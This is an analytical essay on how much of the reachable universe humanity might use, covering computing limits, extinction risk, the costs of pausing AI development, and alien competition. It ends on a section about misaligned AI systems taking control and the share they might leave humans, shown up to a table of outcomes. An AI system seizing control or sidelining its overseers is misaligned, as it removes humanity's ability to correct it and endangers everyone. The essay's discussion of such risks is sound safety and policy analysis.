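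The estimate for digital minds starts with the power available from stars. A swarm of solar collectors around a star like the Sun collects about 10^26 watts, with which computers close to the physical limit of efficiency at room temperature could perform about 10^47 operations per second. If 10^20 stars each shine for 10^18 seconds, the total is 10^85 operations. Bostrom allows 10^18 operations per second to run an emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain. A century-long life takes around 10^27 operations at that rate, so the endowment could provide 10^58 lives.

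Other writers use different values for almost all of these numbers. Bostrom's earlier paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second for a whole brain, which he scaled up from the computing needed to imitate part of the retina. Arbital's figure for each star is only 10^42 operations per second. Ord's middle estimate is 10^22 stars in the affectable universe.

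Starlight is also a poor measure of the energy available. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star radiates only about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime. A civilisation that could convert matter completely into energy, perhaps using black holes, would get about 1,500 times as much from the same stars. Stars make up less than 1% of the mass reachable at 99% of light speed. Most of the rest is dark matter and thin gas between galaxies, and it may never be possible to use either.

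Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others as Bostrom had them.

| Assumption | Bostrom's value | Alternative | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for one mind | 10^18 | 10^14 | 10^62 |
| Operations per second from one star | 10^47 | 10^42 | 10^53 |
| Stars reached | 10^20 | 10^22 | 10^60 |
| Share of a star's mass turned into energy | about 0.07% | 100% | 10^61 |

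Bostrom meant 10^58 as a lower bound, but the second row shows that this holds only if computers get close to the physical limit. The figure also depends on the assumptions that a mind running on a computer is conscious and that its life counts as much as a biological one. If either is false, the relevant figure is 10^35 or one of the larger biological estimates.

One reader of the LessWrong version objects to counting in human lives, because digital beings might copy themselves, live almost forever, feel far more than people can, or merge into swarms in which no individual stands out. Newberry states that he assumes the "human-life-equivalent" remains a meaningful unit over cosmic timescales. These possibilities make the step from operations to lives much less secure, but they don't affect the estimate of 10^85 operations, which depends on physics and engineering.

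### What it costs to erase a bit

Bostrom's limit on efficiency comes from Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

**E = kT ln 2**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Erasing a bit that might have been 0 or 1 always leaves it at 0, which makes the computer's memory more orderly. Total disorder, or entropy, cannot fall, so disorder must increase elsewhere by at least as much as it fell in the memory. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. In surroundings at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of space today, the minimum is a hundredth of that.

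A computer can avoid most of this energy use by not erasing information. In reversible computing, it keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the whole calculation backwards to restore its memory. Errors would still occur, and correcting them means erasing bits, so even a very advanced civilisation would spend some energy on erasure.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that such a civilisation should wait. The cosmic background radiation cools as space expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, a minimum temperature set by the accelerating expansion. That is 10^30 times colder than the background today, so a joule saved until then could erase 10^30 times as many bits. On these figures, the mass of the Earth used then would support more computing than the whole observable universe used now. Refrigerating computers today would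 not achieve the same gain, because cooling them below their surroundings takes energy. Sandberg and colleagues call the strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offer it as an explanation of why astronomers see no aliens.

Their own calculations show that the full factor of 10^30 is out of reach in practice. A computer warms itself as it runs, and very cold objects lose heat extremely slowly. A civilisation the size of a supercluster working near the minimum temperature would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after erasing each bit. They consider 10^-8 kelvin more realistic, which reduces the gain to a factor of about 300 million. At that temperature, a supercluster's matter could supply energy for more than 10^44 years, but the matter may decay before then. If protons decay after 10^33 years, the civilisation would have to use its energy faster and run warmer,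 which would reduce the gain over erasing bits at today's background temperature to a factor of about 400,000.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting. They argue that computers use up negentropy, which they measure as the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could be. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed for erasure when a computer can put its entropy only into a large heat bath at temperature T. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the background radiation was the only place to put it.

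Today's universe has many places to put disorder other than the background radiation. For example, an engine running on the heat that flows from a hot body to a cold one can move disorder out of a computer's memory and into the colder body. This works until the two bodies reach the same temperature, and the number of bits erased by then depends only on how far from equilibrium they were at the start. The background radiation plays no part, so a civilisation erasing bits this way would gain nothing by waiting for the radiation to cool.

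Waiting for the universe to cool helps a civilisation only after it has brought all the matter it can reach to one temperature. The only temperature difference left to exploit is then the one between that matter and the sky, and Bennett and colleagues agree that the civilisation should let the sky get as cold as possible before exploiting it. A civilisation with some spare matter could put off even this wait by building a large empty box, trapping background radiation inside it and using the contents as a fresh place to put entropy. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to take control of matter early, even matter that looks useless.

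Bennett and colleagues have the stronger argument on the physics. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the original reasoning fairly, and the 2017 paper had already accepted that an ordered reservoir could be used instead of energy to erase information, if a civilisation found one "naturally untapped". Bennett and colleagues point out in their reply that such reservoirs are everywhere. The 80,000 Hours podcast had presented the theory in Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Where are the aliens?*, and added a notice the following year that the new paper strongly disputed it.

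The possible gain from a colder universe remains, though, and Bennett and colleagues say that a civilisation gives it up only by releasing entropy into radiation it does not control. Bostrom's computers would do that if they radiated their waste heat into open space, so we cannot simply multiply 10^85 by 10^30. To combine the two, a civilisation would have to contain its waste heat for a trillion years. Bennett and colleagues also warn that their model leaves out much of how the real background radiation will behave, and that in a more realistic model even the final advantage of waiting might disappear.

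### The risk of dying out first

These totals describe what the universe could support if civilisation lasted long enough to use it. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people often treat them as what we should expect. If a civilisation has the same chance r of dying out in every century, the expected number of centuries remaining is (1 − r)/r, however long the stars last. At a risk of 20% per century, which is close to some prominent estimates for this century, civilisation can expect four more centuries.

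Thorstad applies this to an estimate of 10^36 lives for a fully settled Milky Way, which assumes 10^25 people per century for 10^11 centuries. The expected number falls to 4 × 10^25 with a 20% risk per century, 10^27 with a 1% risk, and 10^28 with a 0.1% risk. Even these are overestimates, because they assume the galaxy is full of people from the first century. Other galaxies would add very little to the expected number, because even at 0.1% per century, a civilisation has about one chance in 70 billion of surviving the 2.5 million years that light takes to reach Andromeda.

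The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Many people who worry about extinction think that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. Even a small chance that they are right greatly raises the expected number of lives. If there is a 1% chance that the risk becomes negligible once people have settled the galaxy, the expected number is at least 1% of 10^36, or 10^34, which is a million times more than Thorstad gets with a constant risk of 0.1%. Thorstad's paper mostly sets this hypothesis aside.

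Risk would probably fall somewhat as humanity settled more systems. Newberry notes that every known kind of mass extinction, and nearly every natural catastrophe, affects only one planet. A collapse of the vacuum of space could destroy far more, but physicists put the chance of one at no more than 1 in 10 million per century. If a thousand settled systems each faced separate dangers, the chance of losing them all at once would be tiny.

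Dangers of human or artificial origin may not be separate in this way. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, every settlement descends from the same few designs within two or three generations of copying. This leaves little room for copying errors, but a flaw in the original replicator, or in the AI that controls it, would spread to every galaxy, and the distance between settlements would not protect them from it. The time-of-perils reply therefore works only if the civilisation gets its replicators and AI right before launch.

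Thorstad also doubts that people would fill the available space. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries and are falling in most others, and one projection Thorstad cites has only 20 to 30 billion more people ever being born. In a separate example, settlers spend a thousand years building up each new planet before anyone wants to move on. With five light years between stars, they advance at an average of 0.5% of the speed of light, which would leave almost all of the reachable universe unsettled. Both arguments concern biological people. Thorstad leaves digital minds out of the projections and accepts that their numbers might behave very differently, since copying a program doesn't require raising a child. Probes would also move on without a planet first becoming crowded.

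Newberry accounts for much of this uncertainty by averaging over futures in which humanity stays on Earth, settles the Solar System or spreads further, some of which include digital minds. The average is about 10^30 lives. That is far below Bostrom's 10^58, which describes what could exist if settlement succeeded, but more than a billion billion times the number of people who have ever lived.

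## How much would be lost by waiting?

Each year of waiting puts about one part in five billion of the affectable universe, or roughly three galaxies, permanently out of reach. Because this fraction is so small, anyone who wants humanity to get as much as possible from the endowment should accept a very long delay in return for a slightly better chance of success, provided the delay doesn't create larger dangers of its own. The choice looks different for people alive today, because most of them would die during a delay of several decades.

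### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* opens with an apparent case for hurrying. Bostrom assumes that each star could power 10^42 computer operations per second and that a human mind needs 10^17, so the 10^13 stars of the Virgo Supercluster could run 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 per second. A more cautious estimate, with ten billion biological people around each star, still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

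On these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades, so the change would affect only a tiny part of the total. Failing to settle at all would lose everything. Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian, who counts possible future people as much as present ones, should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The 10 million figure is 1% of a billion years.

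Speed may have no value in itself. Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, points out that its value depends on what causes humanity's end. If something outside human control sets the end date, reaching each stage a year sooner adds a year at the most advanced stage. If humanity's own technology causes the end, that also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses a year at today's quality of life without gaining anything in its place.

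### How small a gain would justify a delay

Bostrom's argument concerns the starlight that goes unused while we wait, whereas Ord's figures in *The Edges of Our Universe* concern the galaxies that slip out of reach as space expands. The radius of the affectable universe is 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times as large, or about one part in five billion per year.

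Suppose humanity has a probability p of getting a full share of the endowment if it goes ahead now. Waiting loses a fraction L of the galaxies but raises the probability by Δ. The delay pays if

**(p + Δ) × (1 − L) > p**

When L is very small, Δ only has to exceed p × L. Since p cannot be more than 1, a delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a full share by more than 1 in 500 million for a ten-year delay, or 1 in 5 million for a thousand-year delay. The table's percentages of galaxies lost are Ord's, and the last column is calculated from the formula.

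| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Proportional rise in p needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 10 years | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 25% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 400% |

The percentages are much the same for craft at any constant speed above about 2% of light speed. Better technology could also make up for a delay. Raising the craft's speed from 80% to 81% of light speed would add almost 4% to the volume they could reach, enough to offset a wait of about 180 million years. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) warns that the sight of whole galaxies receding might push humanity towards "a grand strategy of haste", when only the proportional loss matters.

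The loss from waiting is still small when wasted starlight is counted as well. Bostrom's rule implies a loss of at most one part in a billion per year, so a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about 1 in 100 million. Neither calculation accounts for other civilisations, which might take galaxies while humanity waited.

### A thousand years instead of ten

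In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov expects that AGI built soon would leave humanity only a sliver of the endowment. He argues that most debate about how fast to build it uses "the wrong timescale", because humanity could get that sliver within 10 years or get much more by waiting, perhaps for as little as 1,000 years. The slow loss of galaxies supports his argument. If a thousand-year wait raised the chance of a full share from 50% to 51%, the expected gain would be 100,000 times the expected loss from galaxies moving out of reach.

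Policymakers are now being asked to consider far shorter delays. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes proposals to slow the leading developers by a year or two, about as long as they could wait before a rival caught up. Gan models a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its AI at the original pace, finishing up to 12 months late. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, this reduces the chance of an irreversible loss of control from 75% to 8%.

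Gan's result holds only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces risk. But even if the true reduction were a millionth of the assumed one, it would still far outweigh the galaxies lost by waiting a year. These proposals are limited by the possibility that a rival won't wait. Nesov's thousand-year delay would need an agreement that every capable country kept for centuries.

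### The dangers of a long pause

The galaxies that move out of reach are likely to be the smallest loss from waiting. A loss of one part in five billion per year is 1 in 50 million per century. An extinction risk of 0.1% per century, the lowest rate in Thorstad's examples, is 50,000 times larger, and over a thousand years it adds up to about 1%. Only the part of that risk that an earlier, successful AI would have removed counts against waiting.

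In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from AI against the background risk humanity faces while it waits. Under this model, humanity should keep waiting as long as its chance of a safe transition grows proportionally faster than the background risk accumulates. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

Nesov replies that almost all the existential risks of the next thousand years are human-made. He argues that a world able to enforce a lasting pause on AI could probably control the other risks too, so opposing a pause because of them is self-defeating. This is a fair point about the first few decades, but it is weaker over centuries, because success in one decade is little evidence of success in the next hundred, and an engineered virus may be much easier to hide than a large data centre. *How Do AI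 Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 paper, argues that reducing the other risks first would make a longer delay to AI safer.

A pause could also cause harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. AI work might move to secret programmes or to the least cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively once it ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a control apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarianism.

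A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they will have a personal reason to wait a few more decades, and so will their successors. For a total utilitarian, if a pause had a 1% chance of becoming permanent and preventing settlement altogether, that risk would be as bad as a delay of 50 million years, which would put 1% of the galaxies out of reach.

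Verification is another obstacle. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) notes that countries lack ways to check whether others are keeping an AI agreement, and cites the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Bostrom sees fewer dangers in a pause by a single leading developer, because it needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. That end point also makes the pause far too short for Nesov's purpose.

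### What waiting costs people alive now

Around 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and asks when to launch superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In the simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone who always has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching now gives a higher life expectancy than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

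The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates the best delay, t:

**t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]**

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. These are some of the results:

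| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, so he recommends hurrying to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

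Less would be lost by waiting if medicine improved. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objects that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although one would change his conclusion. Nesov points to cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, and suspects that few people who argue for developing AI quickly care enough about life extension to sign up. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but accepts that very few choose them.

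### Which conclusions depend on future people

Bostrom's formula can also show how much the answer depends on whose interests count. For a total utilitarian, the harm from delay is the yearly loss of the endowment instead of the yearly death rate. Replacing m₀ with that loss and setting m₁ to zero gives the figures below. The figures are based on the assumptions that AI risk starts at 20%, that everything is lost in a catastrophe, and that a successful launch ends the background risk of extinction.

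| Cost of waiting | Best delay if AI risk falls 10% a year | If it falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of present people | 8 months | none |
| Extinction risk of 20% per century | 22 years | 10 years |
| Extinction risk of 1% per century | 51 years | 300 years |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% per century | 73 years | 530 years |
| Lost galaxies only | 175 years | 1,600 years |

A delay as long as Nesov's is therefore best only if possible future people count fully, safety work is slow, other risks are very low, and later benefits count as much as earlier ones. If the future were discounted by 1% a year, an endowment obtained a thousand years late would be worth less than 1/20,000 as much. In practice, safety work would not keep reducing risk at a steady rate for centuries, so the longest delays in the table illustrate the trade-off and are not forecasts of how long a delay would be needed.

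A delay of a few years is much easier to defend. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work halves it every year, even someone who cares only about present people should wait almost four years. Modest concern for later generations lengthens the wait. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might live after them. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and those people could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

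How much weight people alive today give to the future is disputed. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out both future generations and what existing people want. He argues that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

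Replying to similar criticism on LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible position. He also argued that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours speed. A reader in the same discussion cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way. People may well want safe AI for their own sake but be unwilling to give up decades of life for strangers in distant galaxies.

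## How much might other civilisations take?

Astronomers have found no trace of another civilisation, but other civilisations could take most of the endowment before anyone from Earth reaches it. Depending on the model, they might leave humanity a few millionths of the affectable universe or all of it. The range is so wide because astronomy provides little evidence either way. Most of the disagreement is about what to infer from our existence and from how early it comes in the life of the universe.

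### Why an empty sky is weak evidence

The first light to show that a civilisation is expanding leaves at about the same time as its first spacecraft. If the craft are nearly as fast as light, they arrive soon after they become visible. Ignoring the expansion of space, settlers who started a billion light years away and travelled at half the speed of light would be visible from Earth for a billion years before they got here. If they travelled at 99% of light speed, we would have only 10 million years' warning.

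We are also unlikely to be living during the warning period. We could see a civilisation that began expanding a billion years ago if it started within a billion light years of us. But if its settlers travelled at 99% of light speed, they would already have reached Earth from the inner 97% of that volume, and humans would probably never have evolved here. We could therefore see them coming only if they started in the outer 3%. At half of light speed, that outer region would be 88% of the volume.

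The physicist Jay Olson built some of the first cosmological models of expanding civilisations. His *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018) finds that we might see no civilisations beyond the Milky Way even if expanding life had already filled a substantial fraction of the universe. His earlier *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) reports that its conclusions change little under quite different assumptions about how often civilisations appear.

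Our existence does put a limit on how common expansionist civilisations can be. In models of this kind, the fraction of space that nobody has claimed is

**unclaimed fraction = e^(−N)**

where N is the average number of expanding civilisations that would have reached a typical place by now if none had blocked another. Half of space is taken when N is 0.69, and 99.9% when N is 6.9. A tenfold increase in the number of civilisations is therefore enough to turn a half-empty universe into an almost full one.

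Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses this formula to calculate how few launches would have filled half the universe by today, if expansion could have begun 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At 10% of light speed, one launch per million galaxies would be enough. Near light speed, one per billion galaxies would be enough, which at Kipping's galaxy density means about five launches in a region the size of the affectable universe. If launches had been ten times as common as this, hardly any empty space would be left for a species like ours to evolve in. But our existence puts only an upper limit on how common launches are, and is consistent with nobody else ever having launched anything.

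### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues try to estimate the actual number. They model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control, prevent civilisations like ours from arising there, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. The model's three parameters are a power n that describes how the chance of a civilisation appearing grows with time, a timescale for those appearances, and the speed of expansion.

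The power n comes from the "hard steps" theory of evolution. On this theory, advanced life requires several very unlikely events in sequence, such as the origin of life, and each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within time T is proportional to T^n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long is a million times more likely to produce a civilisation.

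Earth's history gives a rough value for n. On the rare planets that complete all the steps in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, and the time left after the last step is, on average, as long as the gaps between them. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12 or 13 steps. About 1.1 billion years remain for complex life, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

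The grabby aliens model sets its timescale by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. The justification is that humanity has some chance of starting one within the next ten million years or so. The date is useful evidence even if our descendants choose not to expand, just as someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping.

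The estimate of expansion speed rests on the fact that we see no other civilisations. In the model, slowly expanding civilisations would usually be visible as enormous altered regions, many appearing far wider than the full Moon. Astronomers see nothing of the kind, so speeds below about a third of light speed are very unlikely, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

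One argument that grabby civilisations probably exist is that humanity seems to have arrived surprisingly early. About 95% of stars live longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer. If planets around those stars are habitable, the hard-steps theory predicts that over 99% of advanced life will appear after today. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are early. If they will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that arises in empty space must do so before then.

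On this model, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, the affectable universe contains nearly 40 billion galaxies, so a typical territory would be between about 0.0003% and 0.08% of it. The share is so small because neighbours would stop the expansion early. According to Olson's *Capturing the cosmos*, an unobstructed expansion launched today would gain galaxies fastest about 19 billion years from now.

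Rivals also increase the loss from waiting. If two civilisations expand at the same speed, delaying one by a year moves their future border towards it by up to half a light year. For the smallest of these territories, the loss is at most one part in 150 million per year of delay, about 30 times the rate at which galaxies move out of reach. A thousand-year delay would still lose less than one part in 100,000 of the territory.

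### The case that we are alone

The model assumes that civilisations are common enough to meet, but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that there may well be none besides ours. People often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for quantities such as the fraction of planets where life begins. This hides how uncertain some of the guesses are. Suppose that this fraction is equally likely to be one in ten or one in 10^30. The average is about one in 20, which implies a universe full of life, yet there is a 50% chance that life is so rare that we are almost certainly alone.

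Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replace each best guess with a range that reflects current scientific uncertainty. They get a 38% chance that the observable universe contains no other civilisation at present, before counting the absence of any sign of one as evidence. That absence makes it more likely that life is rare. Their result removes the main reason to be surprised if we are alone, though it does not show that we are.

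The argument from our early date also has problems. Planets around small, long-lived stars may be uninhabitable because these stars are dim, so the planets have to orbit close in, where flares can strip away their atmospheres and one side may always face the star. If only stars like the Sun can support advanced life, humanity is much less early. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path similar to Earth's, and that such problems would hardly matter on ocean worlds, which seem to be common.

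The hard-steps theory is also disputed, and Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged it in 2025. Complex life might, for example, have had to wait for oxygen to build up in the atmosphere, in which case the timing of evolution on Earth was due more to slow chemistry than to luck. Hanson and colleagues accept that such long delays would lower n. Kipping's upper limit does not depend on the theory.

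A more detailed replication in 2022 used reasoning close to that of Hanson and colleagues but did not reproduce their main result. It found a roughly 70–95% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe, depending on how hard it assumed it is for advanced life to evolve. It also pointed out that Hanson and colleagues are inconsistent, because they estimate n by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but call humanity early by comparing it with civilisations on all planets. If they used the first comparison throughout, humanity would not be especially early. The replication does predict grabby neighbours if planets around long-lived stars are definitely habitable, so better observations of those planets could settle much of this disagreement.

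Expansion may also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky rules out only civilisations that use energy conspicuously on the scale of whole galaxies, and that machines could spread much more quietly. Hanson and colleagues agree that if expanding civilisations change their surroundings only subtly, we can't use the sky to estimate how fast they expand. The neighbouring civilisations in their model could then be slower, and some might already be within view.

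### What our own existence tells us

The largest disagreement is about how to use the fact that we exist. Suppose two theories fit the astronomical evidence equally well. In the first, a civilisation like ours arises once in some vast region, and in the second it arises a thousand times. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours the second theory by a thousand to one, because that theory has a thousand times as many observers in our position. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we consider only how typical we would be among the observers who exist, so the larger number is not in itself a reason to prefer the second theory.

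SIA favours a crowded universe, but the empty sky and our own survival are evidence against too much crowding. Together, they favour a number of expansionist civilisations close to the largest that would still leave room for us. Kipping's simple version of this calculation gives the most weight to a universe that is 63% full today. Under SIA, the 2022 replication puts the chance that we are alone below 0.1%, compared with 70–95% under the form of SSA it used for the comparison with Hanson and colleagues. SIA also implies that only a small fraction of civilisations like ours ever expand, since many could then exist without filling the sky.

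A 2019 simulation found that, under SIA, settlers from Earth would on average find that others had already taken 95% of the galaxies they could reach. The simulation assumes that probes travel at 80% of light speed and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it.

Neither assumption is established, and Kipping acknowledges that no definitive theory of this kind of reasoning exists. Many find it hard to accept that SIA lets people become almost certain, by reasoning alone, that the universe is crowded. SSA's results depend on which observers we count ourselves among, and nobody has a principled way to choose. Someone who thought the two assumptions equally likely should expect humanity to get a little under half of what it could reach. Almost all of that average would come from the possibility that nobody else is there.

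### Humanity's share and the difference humanity makes

How much humanity gets is a separate question from how much would go unused without it. In the 2019 simulation, other civilisations would eventually have reached 64% of the territory that humanity takes. The reachable universe then divides as follows:

| Part of the reachable universe | If humanity expands | If humanity never expands |
|---|---|---|
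| 95% | Others hold it | Others hold it |
| 3.2% | Humanity holds it | Others take it later |
| 1.8% | Humanity holds it | Nobody ever uses it |

Humanity's share is 5%, but its existence adds only 1.8% to the part of the reachable universe that anyone uses.

A 2025 analysis estimated that without humanity, other civilisations would take about 84% of the resources it would have held, or 64% on conservative assumptions. The lower figure comes from the 2019 simulation and the higher one from the 2022 replication. The analysis averages the share taken by others over the possible densities of civilisations, weighting each density by its prior probability, multiplied by the number of exact copies of us that would exist and by the resources each copy's descendants would hold.

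The copies matter because the analysis uses a form of evidential decision theory, which treats a person's choice as evidence about what others in the same position will choose. A large enough universe contains exact copies of us who make the same choice as we do, so the theory counts the effects of all those choices together. Crowded universes contain more copies, so they get more weight, much as under SIA. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of our own choice and gives a very different fraction, below 50% using the 2022 model and below 1% using the 2019 one.

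The 84% figure is therefore mainly a result about how to make decisions rather than an astronomical estimate. It is also rough, because it comes from measuring areas on a published graph. The true fraction could be higher, because Earth will stay habitable for another one or two billion years and might produce a second civilisation if humanity died out. It could be lower if resources decay before another civilisation reaches them.

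If other civilisations would use the resources just as well as humanity would, the gain from avoiding human extinction is only 16–36% of the value of humanity's own territory. If they would create nothing of value, the gain is the full value. If they would do as much harm as humanity would do good, the gain is 1.64 to 1.84 times that value, because humanity would also keep them out.

These figures don't apply to a takeover by AI systems that expand, because they would keep the same neighbours out of the same territory.

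### What could happen at the borders

Hanson and colleagues calculate territory sizes by assuming that civilisations stop where they meet and keep what they hold. They don't predict whether neighbours would fight or live in peace. In the 2019 simulation, other civilisations would eventually reach 64% of humanity's territory, so most of it could be disputed.

War is less attractive if the defender can destroy whatever the attacker wants, though it might still happen if each side feared the other would strike first. Much depends on whether the civilisations' values are linear or satiable. With linear values, a 1% chance of 100 galaxies is as good as one galaxy for certain, so a civilisation loses by gambling on war only to the extent that the fighting destroys resources. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, observes that people would much prefer the certain galaxy. Civilisations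 with similar preferences would have a strong reason to settle on fixed borders.

Two civilisations could also govern some regions jointly, each using part of the resources throughout. If they wanted different things from the same region, both might do better than if they divided it, though each would have to trust the other not to seize the rest.

Bostrom thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These might include advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. The host may have norms, and Bostrom argues that humanity would have both prudential and moral reasons to follow them, just as an immigrant has reason to obey a new country's laws without having helped make them.

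Such norms could decide humanity's share directly. Bostrom suggests that a newcomer might be allowed to use a portion of the resources it controls for its own purposes. Influence over the rules might be divided equally among civilisations, in proportion to energy, or mostly among those that arrived first. He thinks humanity should not insist on whichever arrangement it finds fairest. If older civilisations had more say, humanity might hold a large territory but have to use much of it for other civilisations' aims.

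*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether advanced minds would come to think alike. Deferring to norms is also hard when nobody knows what they are. Bostrom answers that a superintelligence would be better than we are at working them out.

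Bostrom considers it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains other civilisations. Much of his argument relies instead on the possibilities of a simulation, an infinite universe and a multiverse. Civilisations in unreachable parts of an infinite universe could not take galaxies by force, so they could reduce humanity's share only if humanity, or the AI systems acting for it, chose to follow their norms.

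## Would AI systems that took control leave humanity a share?

If misaligned AI systems took control, humanity would probably get either nothing or a very small share of the endowment. People who expect a small share argue that keeping humans alive would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even slight concern for them would be enough. People who expect nothing reply that an AI with no concern for humans would have no reason to give up even that little.

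### From extinction to nearly everything

In the formula for humanity's share, a is the fraction that AI systems leave to human-originated values. This fraction could vary enormously. The table shows possible fractions of Ord's middle estimate for the affectable universe, which is 10^22 stars and 20 billion galaxies.

| Outcome | What humanity would hold | Fraction of the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|
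| Extinction | Nothing | 0 |
| A preserve on Earth | The sunlight that falls on Earth | 5 × 10^-32 |
| A star | Everything the Sun provides | 10^-22 |
| A galaxy | About 500 billion stars | 5 × 10^-11 |
| A sizeable fraction | Billions of galaxies | 10% or more |
| Nearly all | Close to 20 billion galaxies | Close to 100% |

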